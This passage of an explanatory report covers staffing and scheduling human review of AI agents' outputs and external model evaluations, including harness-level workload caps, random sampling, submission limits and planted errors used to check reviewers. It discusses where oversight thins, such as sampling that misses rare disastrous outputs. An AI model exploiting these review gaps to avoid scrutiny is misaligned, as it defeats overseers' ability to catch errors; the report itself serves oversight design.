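These arrangements occupy evaluators for much longer than a one-week test. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that is two person-years of work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will also run two assessments at OpenAI, so METR has work at both companies. People who work on one assessment aren't available for another, so evaluation organisations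 have the same planning problem as the two reviewers, on a larger scale.

Even an embedded team may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that METR's six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He offers no measurements, but the plan should include reading time. If each of the six has 30 productive hours a week and reads for 20 of them, the team has only 60 of its 180 weekly hours left for its own tests.

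Legal duties will add to the demand for reviewers. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final EU Code kept its requirement for independent external evaluation. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They also cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updates the threshold.

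Suppose ten companies each release three models a year, and each model needs four evaluators for 20 business days. That is 2,400 days of work a year, or about 11 people working 220 days each. But if five of the releases fall in the same month, the companies need 20 evaluators at once. Staggering the releases would nearly halve that peak. A shortage could also weaken the requirement to use qualified evaluators, because a company that can't appoint one may claim an exemption, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

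### Handling too much work

If a team does nothing about an overload, the quality of its reviews can fall. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. A team can respond to an overload by slowing the AI work, adding reviewers, reviewing only a sample, or limiting submissions.

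#### Slowing or pausing AI work

A workload cap stops new AI work when too much is waiting for review. Suppose a company's agents create 20 hours of review work a week, but reviewers have only 14 hours for it. If the agents can't start new tasks while 14 hours of reviews are waiting, the queue stays at roughly a week's work, but the agents produce about 30% less. Such a stop could go in the harness, the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the harness can include approval checkpoints.

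Pausing agents to keep the review queue under a cap protects the depth of each review without requiring new staff, and it works immediately. It also gives the teams that run the agents a reason to submit work that is quick to check. But managers will be tempted to raise the cap before every deadline, because the delays it causes are easier to see than the errors it prevents. Pausing everything can also delay urgent repairs, so the cap needs an exception for them. The cap should be set in hours of review, because a limit on the number of items would encourage teams to submit larger ones. Tasks already under way will still finish after the pause begins, so it has to start before the queue reaches the cap.

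#### Adding reviewers

Hiring more reviewers lets a team avoid reducing its AI output or lowering its standards. It works well when the shortage is steady or caused by a few missing skills. It is less useful two weeks before a launch, because new reviewers need training and clearance, and the people who train them are usually the reviewers who are already overloaded.

Hiring more reviewers may also delay overload only briefly if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years, since 1.3^2.6 is about 2. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes tripled in little more than a year. If review work tripled every year, the same doubling would postpone the overload by less than eight months. Reviewers could keep up indefinitely if their numbers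 grew as fast as the work, but the market for specialists makes that unlikely.

#### Reviewing a sample

A team can choose a sample size to suit the number of reviewers, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Sampling works well when single errors do little harm and the team can correct them later. It is poorly suited to rare disasters, because a team that reviews 10% of outputs at random has a 90% chance of never seeing a particular disastrous output.

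Small samples are also imprecise. If 5% of outputs contain a fault, a random weekly sample of 50 has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a team can't reliably tell a rate of 2% from one of 8% using one week's result. Pooling four weeks of samples halves the standard error. A team should therefore review every irreversible action and every item with a very high weight, and sample the rest.

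Overloaded reviewers may take unplanned shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, because reading the code was difficult. Such a shortcut may be reasonable, but unlike reviewing a random sample, it gives no estimate of what the tests miss.

#### Limiting submissions

Limits on submissions suit a review service that can't control how much others produce. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026. Enforcing this limit takes almost no reviewer time because nobody has to judge the content. It also slows the growth of the workload, rather than just delaying the overload once.

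A limit on the number of submissions per person treats every submission alike, even though a patent application with 50 claims takes much longer to examine than one with three. People can also get around the limit by putting more into each submission or submitting under colleagues' names. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes scoring submissions by features that a computer can count, such as pages and claims, and capping the total score that reviewers accept. Anyone who exceeds the cap can still submit but has to wait longer. The paper acknowledges that waiting raises ethical problems, including unequal burdens and delayed access.

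In simulations, this approach postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The simulations used assumed ranges as inputs, and in most of them the advantage disappeared if the effect on workload faded within about six years. The proposal is meant for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and courts. A company that runs its own agents can cap their work directly, which is simpler. Submission limits make more sense for an outside evaluator with many clients, or for a central review team that serves many projects within a company. Even there, urgent safety problems shouldn't have to wait for the next month's allowance.

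### The records a programme needs

A team can improve its schedule only if it knows how earlier schedules turned out. Five kinds of records provide most of that information.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Planned and actual attention time for each session | Correct biased estimates |
| Dates of request, access, start and finish | Separate review from waiting |
| Each overrun, its cause, and the sessions it delayed | Choose Γ and find shared causes |
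| Reviews that the team skipped, shortened or cancelled, with their weights | Measure what the schedule failed to protect |
| Planted errors that reviewers found and missed, with the time they spent | Check that faster reviews aren't worse |

The log should record the reason for each period of waiting. If a session waits ten days, eight of them for the developer to grant access, an extra reviewer can shorten the wait by at most two days. If the log shows only "ten days waiting", the team might hire a reviewer it doesn't need.

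Leaving skipped reviews out of the records can make a bad schedule look good. If the team drops E from every round, the remaining five sessions may all finish on time, and the average wait will probably fall. Recording the weight of skipped sessions corrects this by showing that the team skipped 3 of the 21 units, or 14%. The records should also show who approved each omission.

A promised finishing date is harder to test than an estimate of session length, because each round gives only one result. A team whose plans hold 90% of the time still has about an 11% chance of finishing late in at least three of 12 rounds. It is quicker to replay past rounds under other plans, as when choosing Γ. This assumes that a session would have taken equally long on another day or with another reviewer, so the team should try the most promising plan in a real round before adopting it.

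Somebody other than the reviewer has to create the planted errors, keep a list of them, and remove them before the output goes into use. The team should include them in both quiet and busy weeks. If reviewers find 80% of them in quiet weeks and 60% in busy ones, the team is meeting its deadlines partly by letting more errors through.
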